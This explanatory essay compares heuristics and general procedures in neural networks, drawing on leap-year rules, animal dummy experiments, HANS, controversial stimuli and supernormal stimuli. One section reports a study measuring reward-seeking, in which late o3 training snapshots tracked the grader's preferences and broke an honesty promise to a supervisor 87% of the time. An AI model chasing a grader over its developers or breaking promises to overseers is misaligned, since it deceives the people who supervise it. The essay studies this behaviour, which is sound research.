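# Telling heuristics from general procedures inside neural networks, and predicting where they break

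## What separates a heuristic from a general procedure

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs match a set of examples. No programmer writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Developers judge networks mostly by running them on test inputs and reporting the share of outputs that are correct. They cannot tell from a high score which rule the network follows. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one from features that hold up under new conditions and the other from brittle shortcuts.

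Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. If it can distinguish a shortcut from a sound method, it might also identify the inputs on which the shortcut will fail, before an accident or an attacker exposes them. Researchers in animal behaviour have long worked on a similar problem, because many animals rely on simple rules that work well in their usual surroundings and fail outside them.

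### The leap-year example

Many people decide whether a year is a leap year by checking whether it is divisible by 4. The full Gregorian rule, according to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, also requires that a year divisible by 100 be divisible by 400. So 1600, 2000 and 2400 are leap years, while 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2100 are not.

Treating every year divisible by 4 as a leap year is a heuristic. A heuristic responds to a cue, a feature of the input that is correlated with the right answer (here, divisibility by 4), and is right only where that correlation holds. The full Gregorian rule is a general procedure. It computes what the task requires, so it is right across the task's whole range, up to stated limits. The two rules give the same answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, but not for 1900 and 2100. Inputs like these, for which two candidate rules give different answers, are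 separating inputs.

A third rule, halfway between them, shows why the choice of test years matters.

| Year | Divisible by 4 | Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | Full Gregorian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | leap | ordinary | ordinary |
| 2000 | leap | ordinary | leap |
| 2096 | leap | leap | leap |
| 2099 | ordinary | ordinary | ordinary |
| 2100 | leap | ordinary | ordinary |
| Errors per 400 years | 3 | 1 | 0 |

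The simple leap-year rule, which counts every year divisible by 4, makes three mistakes in a 400-year cycle. The halfway rule, which also excludes every year divisible by 100, makes only one. But between 1901 and 2099, the halfway rule gets 2000 wrong and the simple rule makes no mistakes, so someone who tested only those years would rank the simple rule higher, even though it is less accurate over the full cycle.

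### What a test score can hide

The simple leap-year rule, divisibility by 4, is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so it scores 99.25% on average when tested on years drawn at random from a whole cycle. Many testers would accept that score, and they might never see the rule fail. If two rules give different answers on a share *p* of all inputs, a random test of *n* inputs has probability (1 − *p*)^*n* of including none of those inputs. Here *p* = 0.0075, so a test of 100 years has a 47% chance of missing every error, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 400 draws.

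An adversary who suspects the shortcut can pick 2100 instead of drawing a year at random. That year is then an adversarial input, meaning one chosen or built to make a model fail, and 99.25% accuracy on random years gives no protection against it.

Whether a heuristic causes errors in use depends on how closely the inputs resemble those in training. If a network learned to identify leap years only from examples between 1901 and 2099, then 2096 is in distribution (like the training inputs) and 2100 is out of distribution (unlike them in some respect). The difference is easy to overlook because both are four-digit even numbers only four years apart, and it isn't obvious from the numbers that the divisible-by-four rule fails for 2100.

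Microsoft Excel has a version of this error. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, the early spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 treated 1900 as a leap year because this simplified its handling of leap years and harmed almost no calculations. Microsoft copied the mistake into Excel so that the two programs could share a date system. Excel still returns the wrong weekday for dates before 1 March 1900, but few users notice because few enter such dates. It handles 2100 correctly because it follows the full leap-year rule with one wrong exception, 1900. A tester who suspected the divide-by-4 rule and tried only 2100 would correctly reject that rule but miss the error. An input that separates two rules can therefore rule out one of them without establishing which rule the program uses.

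### Deriving the failure from the inside

Suppose a neural network answers leap-year questions, and researchers inspect its internal state and find that the only property of the year that affects its answer is the remainder on division by 4. The years 2096 and 2100 both leave remainder 0, so the network must give them the same answer. Since it correctly classes 2096 as a leap year, the researchers can predict, without running it on 2100, that it will wrongly class 2100 as one too. By the same reasoning, it will be wrong about 2200 and 2300, and it will be right about 2000 only by luck.

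The argument that a network must fail on 2100 if it nowhere represents divisibility by 100 assumes that nothing else inside the network sets that year apart. A stored exception for 2100 would be enough to produce the right answer. So the researchers have to show that no such mechanism exists, which is harder than finding one. Barez and colleagues list this among the tasks that most need internal analysis, because behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. They also warn that internal explanations are often incomplete, because an analysis can identify one real pathway to an answer and miss parallel ones.

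### The parts of a language model, and the tools for examining them

Most of these networks are language models, which learn to predict how a text continues. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (a year may be one token or several), and outputs a probability for each possible next token. For every token in the text, the model holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers, which use it as a shared workspace, and each layer adds something to it.

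A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens, so that a head could bring the digits of a year to the place where the answer is due. The other component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one token's stream at a time. It consists of neurons, single units that each compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and pass the result through a simple filter. One neuron might respond strongly to years that end in 00. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the effect of a layer is a sum:

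new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, which carries earlier contents forward, so researchers can split the model's final state into contributions from individual components and study them separately. But single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for meaningful patterns across many neurons.

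The leap-year case is enough to introduce the main tools:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity, such as divisibility by 100, from the network's internal state.
- Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes, for instance whether the answer for 2100 turns from "ordinary" to "leap".
- An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's state on one input with its state on another, say part of the state for 2096 with the matching part for 2100, to test what that part encodes.
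- A circuit is the subset of a network's components that, on the researchers' account, produces a given behaviour.

### Why the difference is one of degree

Heuristics differ greatly in how many inputs they get right. The rule "no year is a leap year" is right 75.75% of the time, since a 400-year cycle has 97 leap years. "Divisible by 4" is right 99.25% of the time, and adding an exception for centuries raises that to 99.75%. Each more accurate rule is still the same kind of rule, with fewer separating inputs.

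Combining heuristics blurs the line further. The Gregorian leap-year rule consists of three divisibility checks, each a poor or middling heuristic on its own. Together they are right every time, provided that the check for 400 overrides the check for 100, and the check for 100 overrides the check for 4. A table with one row for each possible remainder on division by 400 would also be right every time, without any real insight. The table's weakness is that a network could learn only the rows for which training supplies examples, whereas three checks learned from a few centuries of examples cover all the rest.

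General procedures have limits too, and where these fall depends on the task. If the task is to apply the Gregorian calendar, the Gregorian rule cannot be wrong, because it defines the right answer. If the task is to keep the calendar in step with the seasons, which is its purpose, the rule is an approximation. It gives an average year of 365.2425 days, while the true length is about 365.2422, and the U.S. Naval Observatory estimates that the calendar will be off by a full day after about 3,300 years. The older Julian calendar added a day every fourth year. Its average year of 365.25 days was too long by 0.0078 days, and between Julius Caesar's time and the sixteenth century the beginning of spring moved from 23 March to 11 March. This drift mattered to the Church, which computed Easter from a spring equinox fixed at 21 March, according to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Introduction to Calendars*.

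Calling a rule a heuristic means little without specifying the task and the range of inputs. For example, "divisible by 4" was the official rule for leap years under the Julian calendar, which was still in force in 1500. It correctly identifies 1500 as a leap year, while the Gregorian rule does not.

### Is a bag of heuristics all there is?

Some writers go further and doubt that networks contain anything except heuristics. A bag of heuristics is a set of many narrow rules whose outputs add up to an answer, with no single procedure behind them. The boldest statement of this view is an October 2024 LessWrong forum post, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*. It defines a heuristic as "a local, interpretable, and simple function" that a network learns from its training data. For example, a component might raise the network's estimate of "dog" when it detects both a dog's ears and a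 dog's snout. On this account, a network copes with new inputs by combining its heuristics in ways that never occurred in training. The network may also plan or search, but it does so using procedures that are themselves built out of heuristics.

The view has some support, including studies of how language models add numbers. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) takes a similar but more cautious view. Mitchell argues that a network with very many parameters can store enormous collections of specific rules, which together can behave like a compact model of the world but will still break in sufficiently novel situations. She suggests that people probably use a mixture of specific rules and compact models, and guesses that limited memory, speed and energy push them towards compact models, which a large network can do without.

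The strong version excludes very little because, as the LessWrong post acknowledges, almost anything decomposes into heuristics if the bag can be any size. By the post's definition, even the Gregorian rule would be a bag of three. A processor running a flawless calendar program also performs only small local operations, but that does not make the program a shortcut. The post relies instead on a claim that evidence could refute, which is that people will be able to understand the decomposition. Simple parts don't guarantee this, since a chip with billions of logic gates is hard to understand even though each gate is easy. The post also questions its own evidence because researchers find simple rules more easily than complex structures, so the published record will overstate how common simple rules are.

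The post's more useful concession for predicting failures is that a list of the heuristics behind a single answer, which it estimates might number between a thousand and a million, may not show what the model would do with a different input. For example, explaining why a network answered "leap" for 2096 does little to predict its answer for 2100 unless the explanation covers the whole class of years.

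Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the main scholarly reply. They accept that language models memorise fragments of text and exploit shallow correlations, but argue that the same models also contain compact circuits that apply one principle to many cases. Part of their evidence is grokking, in which a network mostly memorises its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts answering unseen ones correctly. Measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall during this change, suggesting that a short rule has replaced a long table of memorised answers. This fall is hard to explain if networks improve by accumulating narrow rules. The clearest cases come from small networks trained on narrow tasks, so grokking shows that training can produce compact procedures, but not how often it does so in large models.

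Under the definitions used for leap years, a combination of simple parts that is right across the whole range counts as a general procedure, whatever its parts look like individually. The short rule therefore qualifies, even though a defender of the strong view could still call it a small bag of heuristics. Whether a network uses a general procedure is a factual question about each task. Beckmann and Queloz likewise ask which mechanisms handle a given task within a given model, rather than how to classify language models as a whole. They also find that higher and lower mechanisms coexist, often working in parallel, which makes it harder to predict where a model will fail. A network might contain a working check for divisibility by 100 and still answer 2100 wrongly because the simpler cue, divisibility by 4, has more influence on the output.

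## Finding the cue by changing the input

Biologists were using dummies to find out which cues animals respond to long before neural networks existed. A dummy imitates whatever the animal normally responds to. The biologist changes one feature of it at a time and counts the responses. If responses fall when the biologist removes a feature, the animal was using that feature.

A male European robin attacks other robins that enter his territory. The ornithologist David Lack offered territorial males two dummies, a tuft of red breast feathers and a complete stuffed young robin with a brown, spotted breast. The males attacked the feathers and ignored the stuffed bird. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), the biologist Niko Tinbergen treats this as an extreme case of something common in instinctive behaviour, where an animal responds to a few features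 of a situation and ignores the rest, even when its senses register them. A feature that triggers the response is called a sign stimulus, or releaser. Tinbergen used "releaser" only for features that evolved as signals, but biologists now often use the two terms interchangeably.

In the terms used for leap years, "attack anything with a red breast" is a heuristic, and the tuft of feathers is a separating input. Almost everything with a red breast where robins live is a robin, so an observer could never tell from watching wild birds that red feathers alone are enough to trigger an attack.

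### The red spot on the gull's bill

Herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip of the lower half. Newly hatched chicks peck at the spot, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. In 1937 the German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe showed chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with a natural bill and one whose red spot he had painted yellow. According to Tinbergen, two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red spot and 26 times at the other. Two chicks hatched in an incubator, which had never seen a parent, pecked 115 times at the head with the red spot and 32 times at the other.

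The spot clearly mattered, but painting it over removed both the colour red and the contrast between the spot and the bill. Tinbergen suggested trying other colours and moving the spot to the base of the bill, and he did this with cardboard gull heads whose yellow bills had patches of various colours in various positions. He and A. C. Perdeck published the full series of experiments in 1950. According to Collias and Collias, the two concluded that the sight of the red spot stimulates the chicks' feeding response. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, later tested a related species similarly, showing cardboard models in random order and counting pecks for one minute each. Giving the model a cock's head made no significant difference, so Hailman inferred that the bill was the main part of the stimulus. Some exaggerated dummies drew more pecks than a realistic head did.

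In the data Tinbergen first published, in a Dutch magazine in 1948, the chicks pecked most at a black patch, not a red one. He blamed a mistake in his procedure, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than any other. According to John Whitfield's 2009 news report for *Nature*, which Talpa quotes in *The red spot*, Tinbergen then compared red with black directly, used the result to correct the earlier figures, and stopped mentioning the correction in later accounts. The biologist Carel ten Cate compared those accounts with the original data, which Leiden University still held. In an essay whose abstract Machteld (2013) reprints, ten Cate found that Tinbergen's descriptions of the experiment's timing, method and outcome moved further from the data with each retelling.

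The correction is reasonable in principle because chicks lose interest in a dummy they have seen before. Suppose a chick pecks a new red-patched dummy 10 times and a new black-patched one 8 times, and gives each dummy 10% fewer pecks every time it sees it again. If the experimenter shows the red one eight times and the black one twice, red averages 7.1 pecks per showing and black averages 7.6, even though the chick prefers red.

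To find out whether this had happened, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran the experiment twice with replicas of the original models. In the first version, they showed red more often than the other models, as Tinbergen had done. Red did not come first, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. In the second, they showed every model equally often, as Tinbergen later wrongly said he had done. Red now came first, and the other models kept the same order as before. So Tinbergen was right about the chicks' preference, although his experiment did not establish it.

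Experience changes the cue as well. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, found that inexperienced chicks pecked at a wide range of objects and quickly adjusted their preferences. Ross-Smith also describes a black-headed gull chick that was raised by kittiwakes, another kind of gull, and had the same pecking preferences as kittiwake chicks within three days. A dummy experiment therefore identifies the cue an animal uses at one age, and the result may not hold a week later.

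### The stickleback's red belly

In spring the male three-spined stickleback, a small fish, turns red underneath and defends a territory. Tinbergen and his colleagues made two sets of models, one with red undersides and one in the silver and dark green of females and non-breeding males. Each set included dead sticklebacks and crude imitations. They placed the models in more than 20 occupied territories, in irregular order and with pauses between tests, because a fish that has just fought a convincing model stays aggressive for several minutes and might attack anything shown next. The males attacked red-bellied models much more intensely than the others. Shape hardly mattered, since a crude model with a red belly provoked far more aggression than a realistic one without it. A male raised alone, which had never seen another stickleback, responded the same way.

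The fish responded to where the red was as well as to the colour itself, since models with a red back had much less effect than models with a red belly. Posture also mattered, because the same model provoked fighting when the experimenters held it head down and courtship when they held it head up.

When other researchers repeated the stickleback experiments, some found more attacks on red-bellied dummies, while others found no difference or even fewer attacks. A second experiment by Tinbergen offers one possible reason. He removed the owner of a territory and put a model in its place. Red-bellied models delayed the neighbouring male's invasion, while plain ones had almost no effect. Red therefore provokes a male in his own territory and deters him elsewhere. An experimenter who counts only attacks could find more or fewer of them, depending on how secure the fish feels in the tank. The mixed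 replications leave little doubt that males notice the colour, but they undermine the textbook rule that red triggers attack.

### When several cues add up

M. Leiner had earlier found that female sticklebacks would follow a male even when light of a single colour hid his red belly, and concluded that the red had no function. Tinbergen thought this reasoning was mistaken, because females also respond to the male's zigzag dance and other cues, which may be enough without the red.

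Behind this lies what Tinbergen called the rule of heterogeneous summation, which means that different cues add up to a single total. The animal responds if

motivation + cue 1 + cue 2 + cue 3 > threshold

where motivation is the animal's internal readiness to act. To take invented numbers, let the threshold be 9, motivation 4, the red belly 4, the dance 3 and everything else 3. The total is 14, and without the red it is 10, so the female still follows. In a less motivated female, with motivation at 2, the total is 12 with the red and 8 without it, and hiding the belly now stops the response. Both females use the red belly, but the experiment reveals this only in the second.

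Evidence that cues add together came from several species. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, and they chase a model most often when it is dark, fluttering and nearby. They rarely chased a white model that glided, but painting it dark or making it flutter increased the chases equally. In a cichlid fish, A. Seitz found that the strength of the response depended on how many cues a dummy had, not on which ones.

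The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends and his colleagues later measured the cues on a common scale. Herring gulls roll stray eggs back into the nest, so the researchers placed two dummy eggs on the nest's rim and recorded which one the gull retrieved first. Individual gulls tended to favour one side of the rim. The researchers put a larger egg on the other side to find how much extra size would overcome that bias, and then worked out how much extra size had the same effect as a change of colour or added speckles. Each feature added a roughly fixed amount to an egg's appeal, whatever the other features were.

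Cues do not always add up. Pied flycatchers mob both owls and shrikes, which prey on them. Curio's 1975 study, *The functional organization of anti-predator behaviour in the pied flycatcher*, found that owl features and shrike features do not combine effectively, which suggests that the bird has a separate detector for each predator and that cues add up only within each detector. Some cues are relations between parts. Young thrushes gape towards a parent's head, and when Tinbergen and D. J. Kuenen gave a dummy two heads, the nestlings preferred a 1 cm head to a 3 cm one on a body 4 cm across, but preferred the 3 cm head on a body 8 cm across. An experimenter who varied only head size would have reached opposite conclusions with the two bodies.

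Tinbergen drew two rules from the summation of cues. The experimenter should compare responses with and without the cue, not just check whether a response occurs without it. The experimenter should also weaken the other cues until the one being tested can determine whether the response occurs. Both rules apply to neural networks, whose components add their outputs to a shared residual stream. A network may still give the right answer after a tester removes a cue, because the remaining cues are enough to produce it.

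### The same test on language models

The best-known dummy experiment on language models is HANS, a set of test sentences that Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019 in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. The task is to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second. When the second sentence in a standard training example reuses the words of the first, the first usually implies it, so a model can score well by checking for shared words.

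McCoy and his colleagues suspected three such heuristics, each a special case of the one before. A model might accept the second sentence as implied if all its words occur in the first, if they occur there as an unbroken string, or if they form a complete grammatical unit there. For each heuristic, they generated sentence pairs from templates so that the heuristic gave the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", although the words are the same. "The judge near the lawyer slept" contains "the lawyer slept" as an unbroken string, but it was the judge who slept. "If the judge slept, the lawyer left" contains "the judge slept" as a complete clause but does not imply it.

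The models tested included BERT, then among the strongest language models, and had learned the task from a standard collection of examples. They did well on ordinary test items from that collection, but on the HANS pairs where the heuristics give the wrong answer, most of their scores were far below the 50% expected from guessing. These low scores are stronger evidence of heuristics than scores near 50% would have been, because a model that consistently gives the wrong answer is following a rule rather than guessing. The errors also matched the rules that the researchers had written down beforehand.

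HANS is now mainly of historical interest, because larger models trained on more text did much better on the same sentences. A good score on HANS shows that a model does not rely heavily on those three shortcuts, but the model may still use others. The test set has also been public since 2019, so recent models may have been trained on its sentences or on others from the same templates.

### Searching for inputs that separate two models

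McCoy and his colleagues had to think of the heuristics before they could write the sentences. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) instead had a computer search for controversial stimuli, which are inputs that two models classify in clearly different ways. They wanted to find out which image-recognition network best matched human vision. Ordinary test images were little help because accurate models mostly agree on them.

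Suppose model A should see a 7 in an image and model B a 3. The search gives each candidate image the score

min { A's probability of 7, 1 − A's probability of 3, B's probability of 3, 1 − B's probability of 7 }

The score is high only if all four numbers are high, so both models must be confident and disagree. The program starts with random visual noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75. The search can fail, for instance if both models draw the boundary between 3s and 7s in the same place. When it succeeds, at least one model must be wrong about the image, and nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. Makers of ordinary adversarial inputs, by contrast, have to assume that their changes to an image have not altered what it really shows.

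Golan and colleagues compared nine models of handwritten digits in pairs. They showed 30 people 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones, and asked how likely it was that each digit was present. Most of the models were discriminative, meaning that they learn only to label images. When two of these disagreed, the image usually looked like meaningless noise to people, which counted against both models. The model that best matched human judgements was generative, meaning that it learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for a given image. When it disagreed with a discriminative model, people could almost always recognise a digit in the image, and it was the one the generative model had named. None of the nine models fully explained the human responses.

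Even after training on a wide variety of non-digit images, one discriminative model still detected digits in patterns that people could not read. The extra examples had not removed its reliance on features that people do not use.

The method needs at least two candidate models that a computer can run, and it produces an image without explaining it. A search that compared the divide-by-4 rule with the full Gregorian rule would find 2100 quickly, but someone would still have to work out what is special about that year.

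### Setting two aims against each other

Dummy experiments can also test what a model is aiming at. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, we can't tell the two apart by watching what the model does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and measures it by making the two aims conflict.

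Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable way to test whether a model will comply with it, because a capable model may recognise the test and do what it thinks the tester wants. In one of the paper's examples, a recent OpenAI model took the conflict between the grader's and users' preferences for a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred. The researchers therefore trained the model further on thousands of documents they had generated, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that describe a preference as established fact. They left out any description of AI systems acting on the preference, so that the model could not simply copy such behaviour.

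Their first design changed only one party's preferences, and it failed. They tried it on models that they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and every party's preferences shifted behaviour by roughly the same amount. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must approve of EU law, and adopted the style. The improved design gives two copies of a model opposite accounts. One copy learns that the grader prefers style *f* and the developers prefer the alternative, and the other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

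gap = log-odds of *f* in the first copy − log-odds of *f* in the second copy

where the log-odds of a rate *R* is ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)). A positive gap means that behaviour follows the grader. The logarithm deals with the problem that Tinbergen had with highly motivated animals, because a behaviour that already occurs nearly all the time has little room to increase, however strong the cue.

Most of the tests used choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in a program. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified the favoured party in all three. They then tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap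 in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little.

In one test with more at stake than coding style, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| o3 snapshot | Promise broken when documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken when documents say it rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
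|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late snapshot broke the promise at a rate close to 87% even before it was given any of the documents. So the documents that described a grader indifferent to honesty did not make it dishonest, and the large change came from the documents that described a grader who rewards honesty. In the early snapshot, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because they all discuss honesty at length. Comparing the two copies is therefore more informative than looking at either percentage alone.

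The experiment shows that what the late snapshot had learned about the grader strongly affected its behavior. It cannot show whether the model pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, since both would produce the same gap. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, because a model that tracks the grader when writing code may not do so in conversation.

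### Cues that nobody varied

In all these experiments, someone has to choose what to vary. Delius and Thompson point out in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks* that most work on chicks' colour preferences compared red with blue or yellow and paid little attention to brightness. Two patches of different colours usually differ in brightness too, so an apparent colour preference could partly be a preference for a lighter or darker patch.

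A negative result is just as easy to misread. Tinbergen long believed that grayling butterflies were colour-blind because males chased paper females of every colour equally readily. He later watched the same butterflies looking for food and found that they strongly preferred yellow and blue. They could see colour but did not use it in courtship.

As a safeguard, Tinbergen compared the best dummy with the real animal. If the real animal still draws a stronger response, the dummy lacks some cue that the experimenter has not found. An equal response does not show that the dummy has every cue, since a highly motivated animal may respond fully to a poor dummy. The comparison also does not help to identify the missing cue. Searching for controversial stimuli requires fewer guesses about features, but it can reveal only differences between the models that someone chose to compare. Similarly, Højmark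 and colleagues could measure the influence of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law because they had written documents about those four.

Golan and colleagues imagine a cue that would be easy to miss. Most photographs of pets come from their owners' phones, while most photographs of wild animals come from professionals with better cameras. A network could learn to tell pets from wild animals by traces of the camera that people cannot see. A tester might vary the animal's fur, pose and background for months without finding this cue if every new picture of a pet also came from a phone.

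## Exaggerated cues: supernormal stimuli in animals and networks

In some dummy experiments, animals preferred the dummy to the real thing. Tinbergen called such a dummy a supernormal stimulus, an artificial stimulus that triggers a behaviour more strongly than the natural one. Experimenters can remove a feature to test whether an animal uses it, or exaggerate the feature to test how the animal's rule responds to amounts that never occur in nature.

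### Eggs, rods and bottles

Tinbergen and his students offered dummy eggs to small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey dapples. The birds preferred to sit on a bright blue dummy with black polka dots, though it was so large that they kept sliding off. Gerard Baerends made about 200 dummy eggs for gulls, some of them square or gigantic. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, shape and size mattered much more to the gulls than colour or spots.

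A bird choosing among ordinary eggs might follow a rule of preferring the egg most like a typical one, or a rule of preferring the largest and most strongly marked. A giant egg is a separating input because a bird following the first rule would reject it. The songbirds chose the giant egg, which suggests that they follow the second rule. That rule does little harm in a nest that contains only the bird's own eggs.

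Herring gull chicks pecked more at a red knitting needle with three white bands than at an accurate model of a parent's head. The needle has no head or yellow bill, but it is red all over and its bands add several sharp edges. The chick's rule seems to add up cues without subtracting much for a missing head. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* says more generally that an object combining several such cues can have a stronger effect than almost any natural object. But the needle differed from a real bill in colour, contrast and shape at once, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered most.

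No experimenter set up the third case. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males of the Australian beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and studded with small glass bumps. A male that recognised females by colour and texture would make this mistake, and his rule evidently has no size limit that excludes a bottle. The sighting alone is weaker evidence of a supernormal stimulus than a choice test, since a male might mount a bottle and still prefer a female. In such a test, male silver-washed fritillaries, a kind of butterfly, preferred plain orange paper models to real, receptive females.

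### Why exaggeration works

Suppose a gull's eggs are between 6.5 and 7.5 cm long, and the longer ones hatch stronger chicks. Gulls that prefer longer eggs will leave more descendants. But a gull whose preference stops at 8 cm has no advantage over one whose preference continues to 20 cm, because neither ever finds an egg longer than 7.5 cm. Selection shapes the response only over the range that animals encounter, and beyond it the response can keep rising. *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (Staddon, 1975) gives this explanation of supernormal stimuli.

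*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* points out that a preference for exaggerated objects can evolve if, under natural conditions, animals gain more by choosing slightly exaggerated objects than they lose by choosing excessive ones. In the study, cichlid fish that live in empty snail shells chose among printed replicas. Most commonly, their preference rose up to the most exaggerated replicas, which were three standard deviations above the average shell. Shells that extreme are rare but possible in nature, so the experiment shows an open-ended preference but doesn't show that it extends beyond the natural range.

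If exaggerated signals become common, selection acts on them too. A cuckoo chick's begging call sounds like a whole brood of reed warblers, and the warblers raising it bring more food in response. In a 2001 model of such parasites, Holen and colleagues found that the signal has to stay below a threshold, because a host could use a stronger signal to recognise the intruder.

### Peak shift

Animals can also acquire a preference for exaggeration within their own lifetimes. A pigeon that has learned to peck at a light of one colour will also peck at similar colours, but less as they become more different, a pattern called a generalisation gradient. In an experiment H. M. Hanson reported in 1959, pigeons got food for pecking at a light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, but not for pecking at a nearby wavelength. They then pecked most at a wavelength on the far side of 550 from the unrewarded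 one, an effect called peak shift. Livesey and McLaren (2009) describe it as a widely and consistently reported result in animal learning, though it can be slight. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* describes an experiment in which bumblebees visited the shifted colour about as often as the rewarded one.

The standard explanation combines two bell-shaped curves, or Gaussians. As *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* puts it, the rewarded wavelength activates an excitatory Gaussian and the punished one a negative Gaussian. Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at 1, and let both curves have width 1. The inhibitory curve is half as high here, in keeping with the experiments that Staddon, in *Stimulus Control and Performance*, describes, where inhibitory gradients were somewhat shallower than excitatory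 ones. The response to a stimulus at *x* is then

response(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2) − ½ exp(−(*x* − 1)²/2)

| Stimulus | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| −0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The response is greatest near −0.29, where the animal has never been rewarded. The excitatory curve is flat at its peak at 0, so a small step to the left barely reduces excitation, while inhibition still falls steeply. If the unrewarded stimulus is at 2 instead of 1, the shift shrinks to 0.11, and at 3 it is 0.02. Hanson's pigeons showed the same pattern, with larger shifts when the two wavelengths were closer together.

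Two Gaussians cannot explain a giant egg, however, because the response always falls back to zero far from the rewarded stimulus. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, make this criticism and offer a different rule. They describe a stimulus by the activity it produces in each of the animal's receptor cells, and measure the overlap of two stimuli by multiplying their activities cell by cell and adding up the products. The tendency to respond depends on

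overlap with the rewarded stimulus − overlap with the unrewarded stimulus

Ringed plovers lay light brown eggs with dark speckles, and in 1937 O. Koehler and A. Zagarus found that they preferred dummies with black speckles on white. Treat the nest's background as the unrewarded stimulus. On an invented brightness scale from 0 to 10, let the background be 5 everywhere, and let the egg be 7 between the speckles and 3 on them. The rule then simplifies to

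response = 2 × (brightness between speckles) − 2 × (brightness of speckles)

The nest scores 0, the natural egg 8 and the black-and-white dummy 20. More contrast raises the score until the colours reach pure black and white. The rule also predicts that plovers will prefer a plain egg the colour of the nest to a dark egg with pale speckles, which scores −8. Koehler and Zagarus did not test these other dummies, so Ghirlanda and Enquist call their own account of the plovers provisional.

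The overlap rule fits other experiments better than two Gaussians do. Researchers rewarded some rats for responding to a noise of 78 decibels but not 87, and other rats for the reverse. In both groups, responses rose in the direction from the unrewarded loudness to the rewarded one. By contrast, changing the wavelength of a light alters which cells in the eye respond but leaves their total activity roughly the same. Among stimuli of equal intensity, none overlaps with the rewarded stimulus more than the rewarded stimulus itself does. The rule therefore predicts a shift only if the animal has also learned not to respond to a nearby wavelength, as Hanson found.

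Animals' responses to exaggerated cues level off. Gulls consistently took the lighter of two grey dummy eggs, but they did not reliably prefer a white egg to darker ones. A simple rule can predict which direction of exaggeration will work without predicting the point at which it stops working.

### From pixels to a confident mistake

Ghirlanda and Enquist's rule is an example of a linear read-out, a weighted sum of inputs like the one that each neuron in a network computes:

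response = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + constant

A linear detector's preferred direction is the one in which each input changes in proportion to its weight. Moving an input along that direction raises the response at a constant rate, without limit. Training sets the weights using ordinary examples, and nothing in the formula reduces the response to extreme ones. In practice, pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how far an image can move in that direction. Language models rescale the residual stream before reading from it, so the stream's direction matters more than its size.

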